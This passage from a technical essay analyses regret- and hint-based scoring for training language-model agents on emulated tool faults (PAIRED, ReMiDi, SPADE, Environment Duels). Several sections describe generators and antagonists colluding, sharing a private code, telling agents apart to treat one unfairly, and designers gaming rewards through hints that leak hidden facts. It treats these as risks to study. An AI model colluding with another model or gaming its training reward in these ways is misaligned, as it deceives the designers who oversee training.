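People can audit the faults the judge accepted, concentrating on those the emulator now produces most often or gets the most reward from. If an auditor checks 59 accepted faults chosen at random and finds none unfair, the designer can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the accepted faults are unfair. This estimate applies only to the current emulator, so audits have to continue throughout training. People also disagree with each other. The two annotators of StressSim's conversations agreed only moderately about whether the user had supplied all the required information.

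For many faults, the strongest check compares the response with the state of a working program, because a judge that reads only text can miss many errors. In EnvSimBench, the test of emulated tools described earlier, Liu and colleagues looked at calls that should have changed at least three items of data. When four of the leading models got the data wrong, 50% to 64% of their responses still matched the correct text exactly. A judge reading only the text would have found nothing wrong with those responses, but comparing the data with the results of running the tool's code exposed the errors.

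A designer could therefore keep the shop's records in an ordinary database and let the emulator alter only what the agent reads. The emulator would have to declare each change and the lookup that reveals the true value. A program could then run that lookup to confirm that it returns the true value, and check that the buyer's name still matches the task. The designer would still need the judge for free text, such as a note claiming that the customer has withdrawn the request. The simplest protection against such notes is to stop the emulator from adding them unless the designer has approved the wording.

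## Scoring faults by regret against a second agent

Solvers and judges remove bad faults after the emulator has produced them, but the emulator still earns its reward by making the agent fail. A different approach is to reward the emulator for the agent's regret, which is the best achievable score on a faulty task minus the agent's own score:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

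If no agent can survive a fault, both terms are zero, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero when the agent does as well as possible. The emulator is rewarded most for faults that this agent does not survive but a better one would.

The idea comes from decision theory. Dennis and colleagues credit Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. In their earlier example, the policy that scores 0 everywhere has a greatest regret of 100, while the useful policy, which loses a point in the impossible environment, has a greatest regret of 1. Minimax regret therefore picks the useful policy.

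Minimax regret can also select a policy that doesn't have the best average score. In another of their examples, there are five environments, and a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 everywhere. Each of its rivals scores 100 in four environments but fails in the other with a score of 0, for an average of 80. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its greatest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each rival.

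### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly generated task, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. (The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, and the protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train.) The generator and both agents start from random weights and repeat these steps:

1. The generator builds an environment.
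2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all three.

For tool faults, the emulator would be the generator. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary task reward, with only the generator rewarded for regret. This led agents to solve mazes with longer routes.

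The maze reward shrinks as the agent takes more steps to reach the goal. The antagonist therefore scores highest in mazes it can solve quickly, and the generator earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to find harder mazes.

A pass-or-fail grader creates no such preference for easy tasks. A fault has a regret of 1.0 whenever the antagonist always survives it and the agent never does, however difficult it is. A bonus for fewer tool calls would restore the preference, but it would also penalise the extra lookup an agent needs to check a suspicious price.

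### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy when the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are playing their best joint response to the protagonist. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

They also show that such a policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided three conditions hold. Every score must count clearly as a success or a failure, scores within each class must differ by less than the gap between the classes, and at least one policy must succeed in all of those environments. Tool faults with a pass-or-fail grader can meet these conditions, but fault E, the timed-out refund, does not, because no single policy can be right both when the money has moved and when it hasn't.

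Without the joint best response, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Neither result guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Results in mazes

As described earlier, PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. These results come from five training runs with ten attempts each, so 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts. The agents could see only a five-by-five patch of the grid, which had 169 free squares where the builder could place up to 50 obstacles.

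As the theory predicts, PAIRED's builder started with mazes that had short routes and few obstacles, then gradually lengthened the routes during training. Its agents learned to solve longer mazes.

The result depended on how the builder worked. When it instead chose the contents of each square in order, the longest routes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained builder of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, in which both agents fail and the regret is zero. A language-model emulator should start from a better position, because it can already produce ordinary timeouts that some agents recover from.

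### Regret in the refund example

Suppose the antagonist handles faults A (one timeout) and B (one lookup stays down) somewhat better than the agent does, and neither agent can handle fault C (every lookup stays down).

| Fault | Antagonist's success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret | Reward for failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
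| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The impossible fault goes from the highest reward to the lowest. If the emulator learns by the group-relative method and tries each fault once, the advantages are about −0.59 for A, +1.41 for B and −0.82 for C, so only B becomes more likely.

However, regret gives an impossible fault zero reward rather than a penalty, and zero can be above the average reward. Suppose the agent improves to 1.0 on A and 0.8 on B while the antagonist stays the same. The regrets become −0.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Training would therefore make both B and the impossible fault C more likely. The best-performing versions of PAIRED avoided this by replacing negative regrets with zero. All three faults then get zero reward, and the emulator stops learning until the antagonist outperforms the agent again.

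Regret also doesn't make faults fair. Under fault F, an antagonist that ignores the buyer's name passes while a careful agent fails, so the regret is 1.0, the highest possible. Training would reward the antagonist for its carelessness and push the agent to copy it, so the designer would still need a judge.

### When the antagonist is too weak or too strong

In the earlier example of a lookup that starts reporting prices in cents, a good agent could recover by reading the help page. If neither the agent nor the antagonist reads it, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for a total outage. The estimate can identify a fault as recoverable only if the antagonist has learned to recover from it.

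Gur and colleagues ran into this problem with generated websites, where the original version of PAIRED failed to learn. One reason they give is that the two agents' scores were very similar early in training, so the regret was too small to guide the generator. In their example, a shop's home page has many things to click but only one button that leads to the customer's account. Both agents nearly always click the wrong thing, so the difference in their scores provides almost no information about the page.

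They made two changes. First, whichever agent scored higher on a website served as the antagonist for that website. With scores $R^A$ and $R^P$, the regret became

$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

which is half the gap between the scores and so never negative. Second, they rewarded the generator for adding fewer page elements when the better agent was doing badly and more when it was doing well. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of test tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels. The equivalent for a tool emulator would be a reward for injecting fewer faults while both agents are struggling.

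Letting the agents swap roles doesn't always help. Dennis and colleagues had tried it in mazes, where it did worse than keeping the same antagonist throughout. They suggest the generator and the antagonist can't coordinate if the antagonist keeps changing. The new formula also can't distinguish hard faults from impossible ones, since the gap is zero whenever both agents always fail.

If a designer instead used a much stronger model as the antagonist, the emulator would earn the most reward from faults that are recoverable but too hard for the agent to learn from, as it would with a strong reference solver.

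Even two agents that start out equal can become too unequal in skill. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested PAIRED on a driving game in which the generator designs the track. The generator found tracks that suited the antagonist, the protagonist learned poor driving habits on them, and the tracks became simpler over time. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 5 million training steps the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple tracks that the antagonist found easy, though both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm. Regret stayed high throughout, but the protagonist wasn't learning from it.

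### When the generator and antagonist collude

The generator and the antagonist share a reward, so they can both gain by treating the protagonist unfairly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes an attempt to use PAIRED with a simulated robot. The generator could change the resistance of the robot's joints as the robot moved. It appeared to apply stronger forces when the protagonist was in control and to make the task easier for the antagonist.

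The researchers didn't fully establish how the generator told the two agents apart. The agents may have started to move differently, so the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the generator recognised.

A tool emulator that reads each call before writing the response would have plenty of similar clues. One agent might usually search by email first, or phrase its calls distinctively. The emulator could then time out the agent's lookups and answer the antagonist's normally.

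This could not happen in Dennis and colleagues' hopping-robot experiment, because the generator chose its forces without seeing the robot's state and both agents received the same forces. With tools, the emulator could write the fault as a rule before either rollout begins, and an ordinary program could apply the rule to both agents. But the emulator could then no longer react to what an agent does partway through a task.

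Even with a fixed rule, the emulator and the antagonist can develop a private code. Under fault D, every source shows $48 instead of $84. If the emulator always creates false prices by swapping the digits, the antagonist can learn to swap them back and refund the right amount. Regret is then positive until the agent learns the same trick, which is useless with real tools. The paired test for hidden facts would expose the code, because the antagonist would wrongly refund $84 when the lamp really cost $48.

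### Making training more stable

Mediratta and colleagues found another problem in mazes, where PAIRED's generator settles too early on a narrow range of designs. They added an entropy bonus to reward the generator and both agents for varying their choices. They also had the protagonist imitate the antagonist, since the antagonist by design can often do what the protagonist can't.

They trained agents on mazes with 25 obstacles and tested them on 12 other mazes, averaging over five training runs.

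| Method | Average share of test mazes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With the entropy bonus | 45% |
| With imitation | 18% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust PLR, a method without an antagonist | 64% |

Imitation helped only when combined with the bonus. Together they brought PAIRED close to Robust PLR, and the remaining difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

The changes that worked best depended on the task. When mazes could have up to 60 obstacles, the entropy bonus alone did best. In the driving game, the best version combined the bonus with imitation in both directions and beat Robust PLR on copies of Formula One tracks. These results give little indication of which changes a tool emulator would need. Imitation would also be risky with unfair faults, because under fault F the agent would be copying an antagonist that pays out without checking the name.

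### When the estimate rewards luck

PAIRED uses the antagonist's best score from several attempts, which Dennis and colleagues found less noisy than a single score. This makes sense in a maze, where the walls don't move and a route that worked once will work again, but much less sense when success depends on a hidden fact that can change between attempts.

Suppose under fault E, the timed-out refund, the money has moved half the time, so any agent succeeds half the time whether it repeats the refund or not. If the antagonist makes four attempts, its best score is 1 unless all four fail, so its best score averages $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 0.94. The agent's average is 0.5, which gives an estimated regret of 0.44 even though neither agent has anything to learn.

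More generally, if both agents succeed with probability $p$ and the antagonist makes $k$ attempts, the estimated regret averages

$$1 - (1-p)^k - p$$

Extra attempts by the antagonist increase the bias. With four attempts, the bias peaks at 0.47, for faults that each agent survives 37% of the time. With eight, it peaks at 0.65, for faults that each survives 26% of the time.

This can affect which faults the emulator generates. At first, the same method estimates fault B's regret at about 0.70, because the antagonist almost always succeeds at least once in four attempts. After the agent's success rate on B rises to 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.20. The estimate for fault E is still 0.44, so the emulator scores higher by giving the agent a fault whose outcome is a coin flip.

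Subtracting one average from the other removes the bias, but the result is noisy. With four attempts each, the estimate for fault E is typically off by about 0.35. Replacing negative estimates with zero creates a new bias, and fault E earns about 0.14 on average. The formula used by Gur and colleagues has the same weakness. With one attempt each, the agents get different results half the time, so fault E earns 0.25 on average.

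Another way to separate skill from luck is to save the antagonist's successful strategy and rerun it with newly drawn hidden facts. The strategy "use the other lookup" would keep working under fault B, while "repeat the refund" would fail half the time under fault E.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Even when regret is calculated exactly, the emulator can keep returning to fault E indefinitely. The version in which the money has moved looks the same to the agent as the version in which it hasn't, but the two require opposite actions. Regret is measured against the best policy for each version separately, and that policy always succeeds. No single policy can succeed more than half the time in both, so the agent's regret is always 0.5 or more in at least one of them. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret and illustrate it with their pair of T-shaped mazes.

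An emulator that maximises regret would keep using the two versions of fault E and neglect faults the agent could still learn from. If the agent survives fault B 60% of the time and a perfect agent would always survive it, the regret for B is only 0.4. Fault E gives higher regret, so the emulator stops using B and the agent no longer practises it.

An antagonist would see the same timeout as the agent, so it couldn't be right in both versions either. But it could coordinate with the emulator. The emulator could use only the version in which the money hasn't moved, while the antagonist always repeats the refund. Once the agent learned to repeat it too, the emulator could switch to the other version and the antagonist could stop repeating the refund. The guarantee for PAIRED assumes that the generator and the antagonist coordinate this well.

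### Experiments on stagnation

Beukman and colleagues tested a method with access to the exact regret. The method could train agents on T-shaped mazes, which had an irreducible regret of 1, or on ordinary mazes, where regret could not exceed 0.9. It trained them almost entirely on the T-shaped mazes, and they did poorly on ordinary ones.

The effect is even clearer in a game with 64 levers, where one lever is correct and the agent is sometimes shown which. The researchers made the rewards and penalties ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so those rounds had the highest regret. The method therefore trained its agents almost entirely on rounds with hidden answers, where a guess is right one time in 64, and they never learned to pull the correct lever even when they were shown which one it was.

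Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages:

1. Train the agent until its greatest regret stops falling.
2. Fix what the agent does in every situation that can arise in the environments used so far.
3. Remove those environments, along with any that look exactly the same to the agent.
4. Train on what remains, and repeat.

Fixing the earlier behaviour preserves the minimax-regret guarantee, and in theory no stage can raise the greatest regret in the remaining environments. In the lever game, agents trained this way guessed when the answer was hidden and were always right when it was visible. A simulated four-legged robot scored 257 on a walking task with ReMiDi and −50 with the standard method, which spent most of its training on unguessable tasks.

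The researchers designed these tests to produce irreducible regret. They note that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could do well in every environment and partly because methods estimated regret imperfectly. Tool faults are more likely to cause it, because a timeout hides whether the action went through.

ReMiDi would be hard to apply directly to a language-model agent. It requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur in each environment, and an emulator can word the same timeout in many ways. Updating the model on other faults could also change what it does after a timeout.

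It would be simpler to base the best achievable score on the stricter definition of recoverable, which requires a single policy to work in every situation that looks the same to the agent. The best achievable score for fault E is then 0.5, and an agent that tosses a coin has no regret. The designer would have to identify which versions look alike to the agent, as with the paired tests for hidden facts.

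### Estimating regret without an antagonist

Estimating regret from the agent's own rollouts avoids collusion and the need to train a second agent. Jiang and colleagues do this in Robust PLR (prioritised level replay). A random generator proposes environments, and the agent attempts each one without learning from it. The program stores the environments with the highest estimated regret, and the agent trains only on those.

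At equilibrium, with exact regret, this method has the same minimax-regret guarantee as PAIRED. But in mazes, agents it trained for 250 million steps or fewer outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. For tool faults, an emulator could propose faults without being trained, which would stop it from drifting. The program would still favour any fault whose regret it overestimated.

Jiang and colleagues used two estimates of regret, both of which rely on a network that predicts the agent's score at each step, as in proximal policy optimisation. The first, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent does better than predicted. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted score from the highest score the agent has achieved in that environment.

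Impossible faults tend to score low on both estimates, because the agent never succeeds. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that both also favour environments the agent already solves often. In hard environments, the agent usually does worse than predicted and seldom achieves a high score to serve as the benchmark.

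Their own estimate, maximised negative advantage, compares the most promising point in a rollout with what happened afterwards. It treats that point as evidence of what the agent could have achieved. Suppose an agent finds the order and the predicted success rate rises to 0.7, but the refund call is down for the whole task. The drop from 0.7 to 0 counts as regret, even though no agent could have issued the refund.

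Mead and colleagues recognise this danger and give a score of zero to any environment the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible environments, but also hard ones the agent hasn't solved yet. In grid mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key to open a locked door, their estimate clearly outperformed the two older ones.

They also trained a generator that builds a maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. The generator can then receive a reward soon after each choice, instead of waiting until the maze is complete. It did better than the replay methods as mazes grew, though training took about four times as long. The approach would suit a tool emulator, which also generates its environment piece by piece as the agent makes calls.

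In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) drop regret and score an environment by how much a trial update on it changes the agent's weights. They argue that regret measures what an agent could learn in theory, which may be beyond its current ability. On a standard set of grid mazes, their method averaged 0.964 over the middle half of its results, compared with 0.808 for the best existing method.

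But the size of an update doesn't show whether it is useful. Under fault E, the agent's lucky successes would still change its weights. Impossible faults would cause no change under group-relative training, because equal scores produce no advantage. If training instead uses a network that predicts scores, errors in its predictions could change the agent's weights even when the fault is impossible.

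The table compares how each method would treat three difficult cases with a pass-or-fail grader. For fault E, we assume that the money has moved half the time and that the predicted success rate is 0.5.

| Method | Impossible fault | Fault E as a coin flip | Recoverable fault the agent has never survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist's best of four minus agent's average | 0 | 0.44 | High if the antagonist survives it, otherwise 0 |
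| Positive value loss | Low | Above 0 | Low |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 or below | 0.5 after one success | 0 or below |
| Maximised negative advantage | 0, by rule | Above 0 | 0, by rule |
| Size of the weight change | 0 with group-relative training | Above 0 | 0 with group-relative training |

Before the agent has survived a fault, only the antagonist can show that the fault is recoverable. All five methods can treat a lucky outcome as evidence that a fault is worth learning from.

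Group-relative training has no network to predict scores, so a designer would have to adapt the first three antagonist-free estimates. For maximum Monte Carlo, the group's average could replace the prediction. The estimate would then be 0 for an impossible fault and 0.875 for a fault that the agent survived once in eight attempts.

### Prospects for emulated tools

No published study appears to have trained a tool emulator on regret against an antagonist. Gur and colleagues ran the closest test, using generated websites, but their agents were small networks that filled in forms, and their generator arranged ready-made page components. The evidence on collusion comes from a simulated robot, and most of the evidence on instability and on estimating regret without an antagonist comes from mazes and driving games.

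Researchers discuss using regret to generate training environments for language models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents PAIRED as a way to avoid worlds that are merely impossible. In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues replace the antagonist with a copy of the agent that receives a hint.

One obstacle to using a separate antagonist is the extra compute. If Yue and colleagues had given an antagonist as many attempts as their agent, they would have needed about 520,000 training rollouts instead of about 260,000, and they would have had to train a second language model. A first experiment could use less compute by skipping training. Researchers could run two existing agents on a fixed set of faults, including some known to be impossible to recover from and some where recovery depends on luck, and see which faults get the highest regret estimates.

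## Scoring faults by how much a hint helps

An antagonist means training a second agent, which is expensive, and its skill can drift away from the first agent's. A cheaper way to estimate regret is to give the agent itself a privileged hint, meaning information about the task that it receives in some attempts and not in others. The agent attempts each faulty task both ways, and the emulator's reward is the difference:

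$$H(\theta) = V(\pi, \theta \mid h) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $V(\pi, \theta \mid h)$ is the agent's success rate when it has the hint $h$. Like regret, the difference is near zero if the agent fails either way or succeeds either way. It is large only when the agent fails without the hint but succeeds with it, which suggests that the agent could learn to succeed without the hint.

### One model in two roles

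The fullest trial of this idea is SPADE, in which Liu and colleagues train one language model both to write practice environments and to solve them. The model writes whole environments as Python programs, not faults in existing tools. Training repeats these steps:

1. As designer, the model reads a document sampled from a large collection and some earlier environments in which hints helped a lot, then writes a new environment.
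2. A program checks that the environment runs. In a separate call, the model reads the environment's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences.
3. As agent, the model attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. It never sees the source code.
4. The designer's reward depends on the difference between the two averages, and the agent's reward depends on completing the task.
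5. Reinforcement learning updates the single set of weights that plays both roles.

The agent learns only from its attempts without the hint. It trains on the same environments for several rounds before the designer replaces them, but the hinted attempts happen only once, so they add 25% to the number of attempts in the games Liu and colleagues generated and 12.5% in the tool-use tasks. An antagonist that made as many attempts as the agent would add 100%.

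### The reward in practice

Liu and colleagues give the difference $H$ a weight of 0.4 in their reward. The other 0.6 is for keeping the agent's unaided success rate between 0.4 and 0.6, and this part of the reward shrinks the further the rate lies outside that band. To score $H$, they replace negative differences with zero and divide by 0.15 to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale stops at 1, as its stated range implies, a hint that raises success by 15 percentage points gets the same score as one that raises it by 90.

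The band was meant to control difficulty, and the hint term was meant to identify the most teachable environments within it. But an environment can earn 60% of the maximum reward even if the hint is useless.

### Tool-use environments and their checks

In the tool-use setting, each program contains simulated tools, the records they act on, and three to five user instructions that arrive one at a time. Each instruction has a success criterion, a short test of the records that determines when the agent has completed it. The agent earns its reward only by completing every instruction. The hint is a step-by-step plan, such as looking up a record, updating it and then reconciling the result. The agent still has to find the exact arguments by calling the tools.

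These tools are ordinary code, so no emulator writes their responses. About one environment in five includes a failure the agent must handle, such as a locked card or a denied request. But Liu and colleagues did not inject faults into working tools or test whether their agents had become better at handling them.

The designer's prompt contains a rule very close to the definition of recoverable. Every value a criterion requires must appear either in the user's instruction or in a tool response the agent can read. In the prompt's example of a broken task, the user asks for a visit "next week", but the criterion requires a date on or after a particular day that appears in neither the instruction nor any tool response.

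A program then loads the environment, tries a few actions, and discards the environment if it crashes. A second program resets the environment under several random seeds and runs every success criterion on the starting records. Finally, a language model looks for criteria that no tool can satisfy, that are true before the agent acts, or that depend on information the agent can't get.

The repeated resets reject an environment only if a criterion produces an error under every seed, so a criterion that runs without error but can never become true will pass. The language model is therefore the only real check on whether the task is possible.

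Some broken criteria evidently got through. In one published banking environment, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the criterion doesn't test which account the money came from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss this kind of error. In another environment, the user asks for all new high-priority support tickets, and the criterion is that the records contain exactly two. Looking up tickets doesn't change how many there are, so either the criterion was already true before the agent acted, or the agent couldn't make it true by following the instruction.

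Liu and colleagues list avoiding reward hacking as part of their recipe, but they don't report how many tool-use environments each check rejected or describe any attempt by the designer to exploit the reward. The nearest figures are for the games, where 84.9% of the programs ran exactly as the model wrote them and a language model rated 97% to 98% of the environments as well posed throughout training.

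### What the equilibrium result assumes

Liu and colleagues also analyse an idealised version in which the designer is rewarded only for how much the hint helps. They prove that at any equilibrium where neither role randomises between policies, the agent does as well as possible without hints on every valid environment, including those the designer never proposes.

At equilibrium, the agent is already doing its best on the environments the designer proposes, so the hint doesn't help there and the designer's reward is zero. If the agent could still improve on some other valid environment, the hint would help there, and the designer could earn more by proposing only that one. The designer can't earn more at equilibrium, so the hint can't help on any valid environment.

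The proof needs these assumptions:

- The designer proposes only valid environments, with consistent rules and a grader that can judge the outcome.
- With the hint, any agent reaches exactly the best score that is possible without it.
- Some single policy can match the hinted scores in every environment without receiving hints.

Fault D, where every source gives the price as $48 instead of $84, violates the last assumption. A hint that states the true price lets an agent succeed both under fault D and when the lamp really costs $48. No single policy without hints can succeed in both cases, because they look the same. If the hidden price instead changes between attempts at the same environment, a hinted agent beats every unhinted one, so the second assumption fails.

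The theorem therefore applies only where the agent could work out everything in the hints for itself. It also assumes that each environment's hint is fixed, but the weights of the model that writes the hints keep changing during training.

### Results and what they can be credited to

Liu and colleagues trained models with 4 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. When the practice environments were games, the largest model's average score rose by 8.1 points across eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks, none of which involves tool faults.

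The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method changed or removed. The table shows how each version's best checkpoint scored on the same eight benchmarks.

| Version of the 30B model | Average | What differs from full SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | No training |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | Nothing |
| Learning-progress reward | 55.9 | The designer's reward |
| No source documents | 53.5 | The documents |
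| No memory of past environments | 53.2 | The memory |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | The designer model, its training and the memory |
| Untrained designer without memory | 40.5 | The designer's training and the memory |

The last two versions change several things at once, so the drop to 40.5 might come from leaving the designer untrained, from removing the memory, or from the two together. Removing the source documents is a cleaner test. That version fairly clearly scored lower because its designer repeated itself, at one point writing the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

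The learning-progress reward measures how far the agent's success on an environment differs, in either direction, from its recent average on the same skill. An environment the agent always fails can therefore receive as high a reward as one it always solves. Despite this flaw, training with this reward improved on the untrained model by 5.7 points, about 70% of SPADE's gain.

That comparison doesn't isolate the hint's effect either, because full SPADE also rewards a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6. A version with that reward and no hints would show what the hints add, but Liu and colleagues don't include one.

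After training in tool-use environments, the 30B model gained 13.9 points (from 62.0 to 75.9) on the agent tasks of ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark. It gained 5.7 points on BFCL v4 multi-turn, which tests function calling over several turns, and 3.6 on τ²-Bench. Of the three, the ACEBench tasks are most like the environments the designer wrote. The ablations used only games, so they don't show how much of the gains came from the hints and how much from extra practice with tools.

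For the two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches of training, meaning that the agent did worse with the hints than without them. Both models still improved, by 5.2 and 5.7 points on the games' eight benchmarks. The hint term adds nothing when a hint hurts performance, so the success band probably accounted for much of the designer's training in those runs.

### When the hint contains the missing fact

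The main objection to this reward is that a hint can supply a fact the agent has no way of learning. The agent then succeeds only with the hint, just as it would if it lacked a skill it could learn.

Suppose the hint for fault B, where one lookup stays down, is that the lookup by email returns the same order. The hint for fault D is that the lamp cost $84, and the hint for fault E, the timed-out refund, is that the money has not moved. The table gives illustrative success rates, the difference the hint makes, and the reward under SPADE's formula, assuming the band's share falls to zero at a distance of 0.25 beyond either edge.

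| Fault | Without the hint | With the hint | Difference | SPADE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: one lookup stays down | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| D: every source shows $48 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| E: the refund call times out | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

If the emulator's reward is the difference alone, its reward is highest for fault D, which no agent can recover from. The agent trains without the hint, so all its rollouts under fault D fail and it learns nothing from them. Fault C, where every lookup is down, would give the emulator the same reward with the same hint. Scoring with an antagonist would avoid this problem unless the antagonist had a private way to get the price, because it receives the same false responses as the agent.

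SPADE's success band helps with fault D only at first. Once the agent survives fault B 80% of the time alone and 85% with the hint, the reward for B is about 0.25, while the reward for D is still 0.40. The band makes the problem with fault E worse, because an agent that guesses whether to repeat the refund succeeds half the time, which is in the middle of the band. If the hint reveals whether to repeat the refund, fault E gets the maximum reward.

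The reward also encourages the designer to move information from the task into the hint. During training, the share of SPADE's physics games that stated the governing formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the environments became usefully harder. They may be right, since a language model can often recall a formula or work it out from experiments. But in one of their published examples, the hint gives the agent almost the entire pattern of measurements it needs, and raises its average score from 0.00 to 1.00. The prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, but a hint can determine whether the agent succeeds without revealing it.

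### Games that only hinted models could win

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from text games that this happens in practice. Nine leading models each wrote ten games for one another, with a hint for each game. The models were told to aim for games that capable players lose without the hint and win with it. Every model played all 90 games from four starting seeds, with and without the hint, with up to 24 actions per attempt.

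The authors then revised each game once after seeing records of how the other models had played it. After the revision, the average success rate without hints fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, while the rate with hints stayed near 91%. The hints' average benefit therefore rose from 6.3 to 13.4 points, so the hints could resolve most of the added difficulty.

None of the games involved faulty software tools, but two came close to silent faults. In one, the player must diagnose a cooling system whose temperature probe may give false readings. In the other, the gauges, warning lights and self-checks all depend on the same unreliable sensor connection, so they can all agree and still be wrong. An independent measurement that exposes the true problem makes a silent fault fair, and both games include one.

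Jin and colleagues audited every instance (one game with one seed) in which all nine models had failed either with the hint or without it. Three of the 360 instances met this condition:

| Instance | Models that won without the hint | Models that won with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game by Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Invalid |
| Game by Gemini 3.8 Flash, first seed | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Invalid |
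| Game by Gemini 3.8 Flash, second seed | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Invalid |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each inspected the source code and the players' attempts. Both found a series of actions that won each instance when replayed, but still judged all three invalid, as did a separate manual review. The instances were winnable but unfair. In the Qwen game, players needed to know delivery deadlines that appeared only after the delivery. In the Gemini game, the stated rule for how temperature changes didn't match the code.

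The hint raised the success rate by 89 points in one of these instances and by 44 in the other two, compared with an average of 13.4 across the games, so a designer trained on hint benefit would have learned to write more games like them. In this sample, every instance that no model could win alone but some could win with a hint was invalid.

Three instances from two games are too few to show how common the problem is. The audit also looked only at instances that defeated all nine models, so it would have missed an unfair game that one model won by luck. The problem appeared even though the instructions given to the game authors banned secrets that players couldn't discover, and each author had reviewed its own game in a fresh session for missing information.

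### Hints that make things worse

The same games help explain why estimated regret can be negative. Hints written by the strongest models turned 17.7% of the weakest models' successful attempts into failures, compared with at most 7.7% for other hints. Strong models tended to describe the underlying mechanism and leave the player to work out what to do, while weaker models named the trap and the right move. Weak players given a strong model's hint often committed too early. They failed after a median of 13 actions, whereas without the hint they had explored slowly and won in 20.

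SPADE's smaller models had negative regret even though they wrote their own hints, so a mismatch between a strong author and a weak reader can't fully explain the result. A model may also write a poor hint or follow a good one badly. In either case, the emulator would get no credit for a recoverable fault that the agent could have learned from. Testing several hints per fault can reduce this risk, but choosing the most helpful one would also favor hints that reveal hidden facts.

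### Does hint benefit predict learning?

The case for this reward depends on agents learning most from the tasks where hints help them most. Jin and colleagues tested this by training four copies of Qwen3.8-27B without hints, each on 200 games by a different author. They compared each copy's average gain on five benchmarks with how much that author's hints had helped the model in the original games before training.

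| Author of the training games | Benefit of the author's hints to Qwen3.8-27B | Average gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

The order matches, which is encouraging, but there are only four authors. If hint benefit had nothing to do with learning, the gains would still line up this well one time in twelve. Each author's benefit also comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so the highest and lowest differ by only about five attempts.

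The result is about the models that wrote the games, not about individual games. Jin and colleagues did not select the games whose hints helped most and test whether training on them worked better. An emulator's reward would effectively make that selection. The original contest does give one reason not to reward difficulty alone, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games of the nine models, but training on them achieved almost nothing.

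### What a safe hint may contain

A hint should show what the agent could achieve by acting better on the information available to it. It may therefore contain strategy, or facts the agent could obtain through its tools, but never hidden state.

The stricter definition of recoverable makes this precise. A hint is safe if it would be the same in every situation in $C(\theta)$, the set that the agent's lookups can't tell apart from fault $\theta$. Let $\pi_h$ be the agent acting with such a hint. Nothing in its behaviour depends on hidden facts, so an agent without the hint could in principle act the same way, provided it had enough steps to look up any facts the hint supplied. It follows that

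$$\min_{\theta' \in C(\theta)} V(\pi_h, \theta') \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \min_{\theta' \in C(\theta)} V(\pi, \theta')$$

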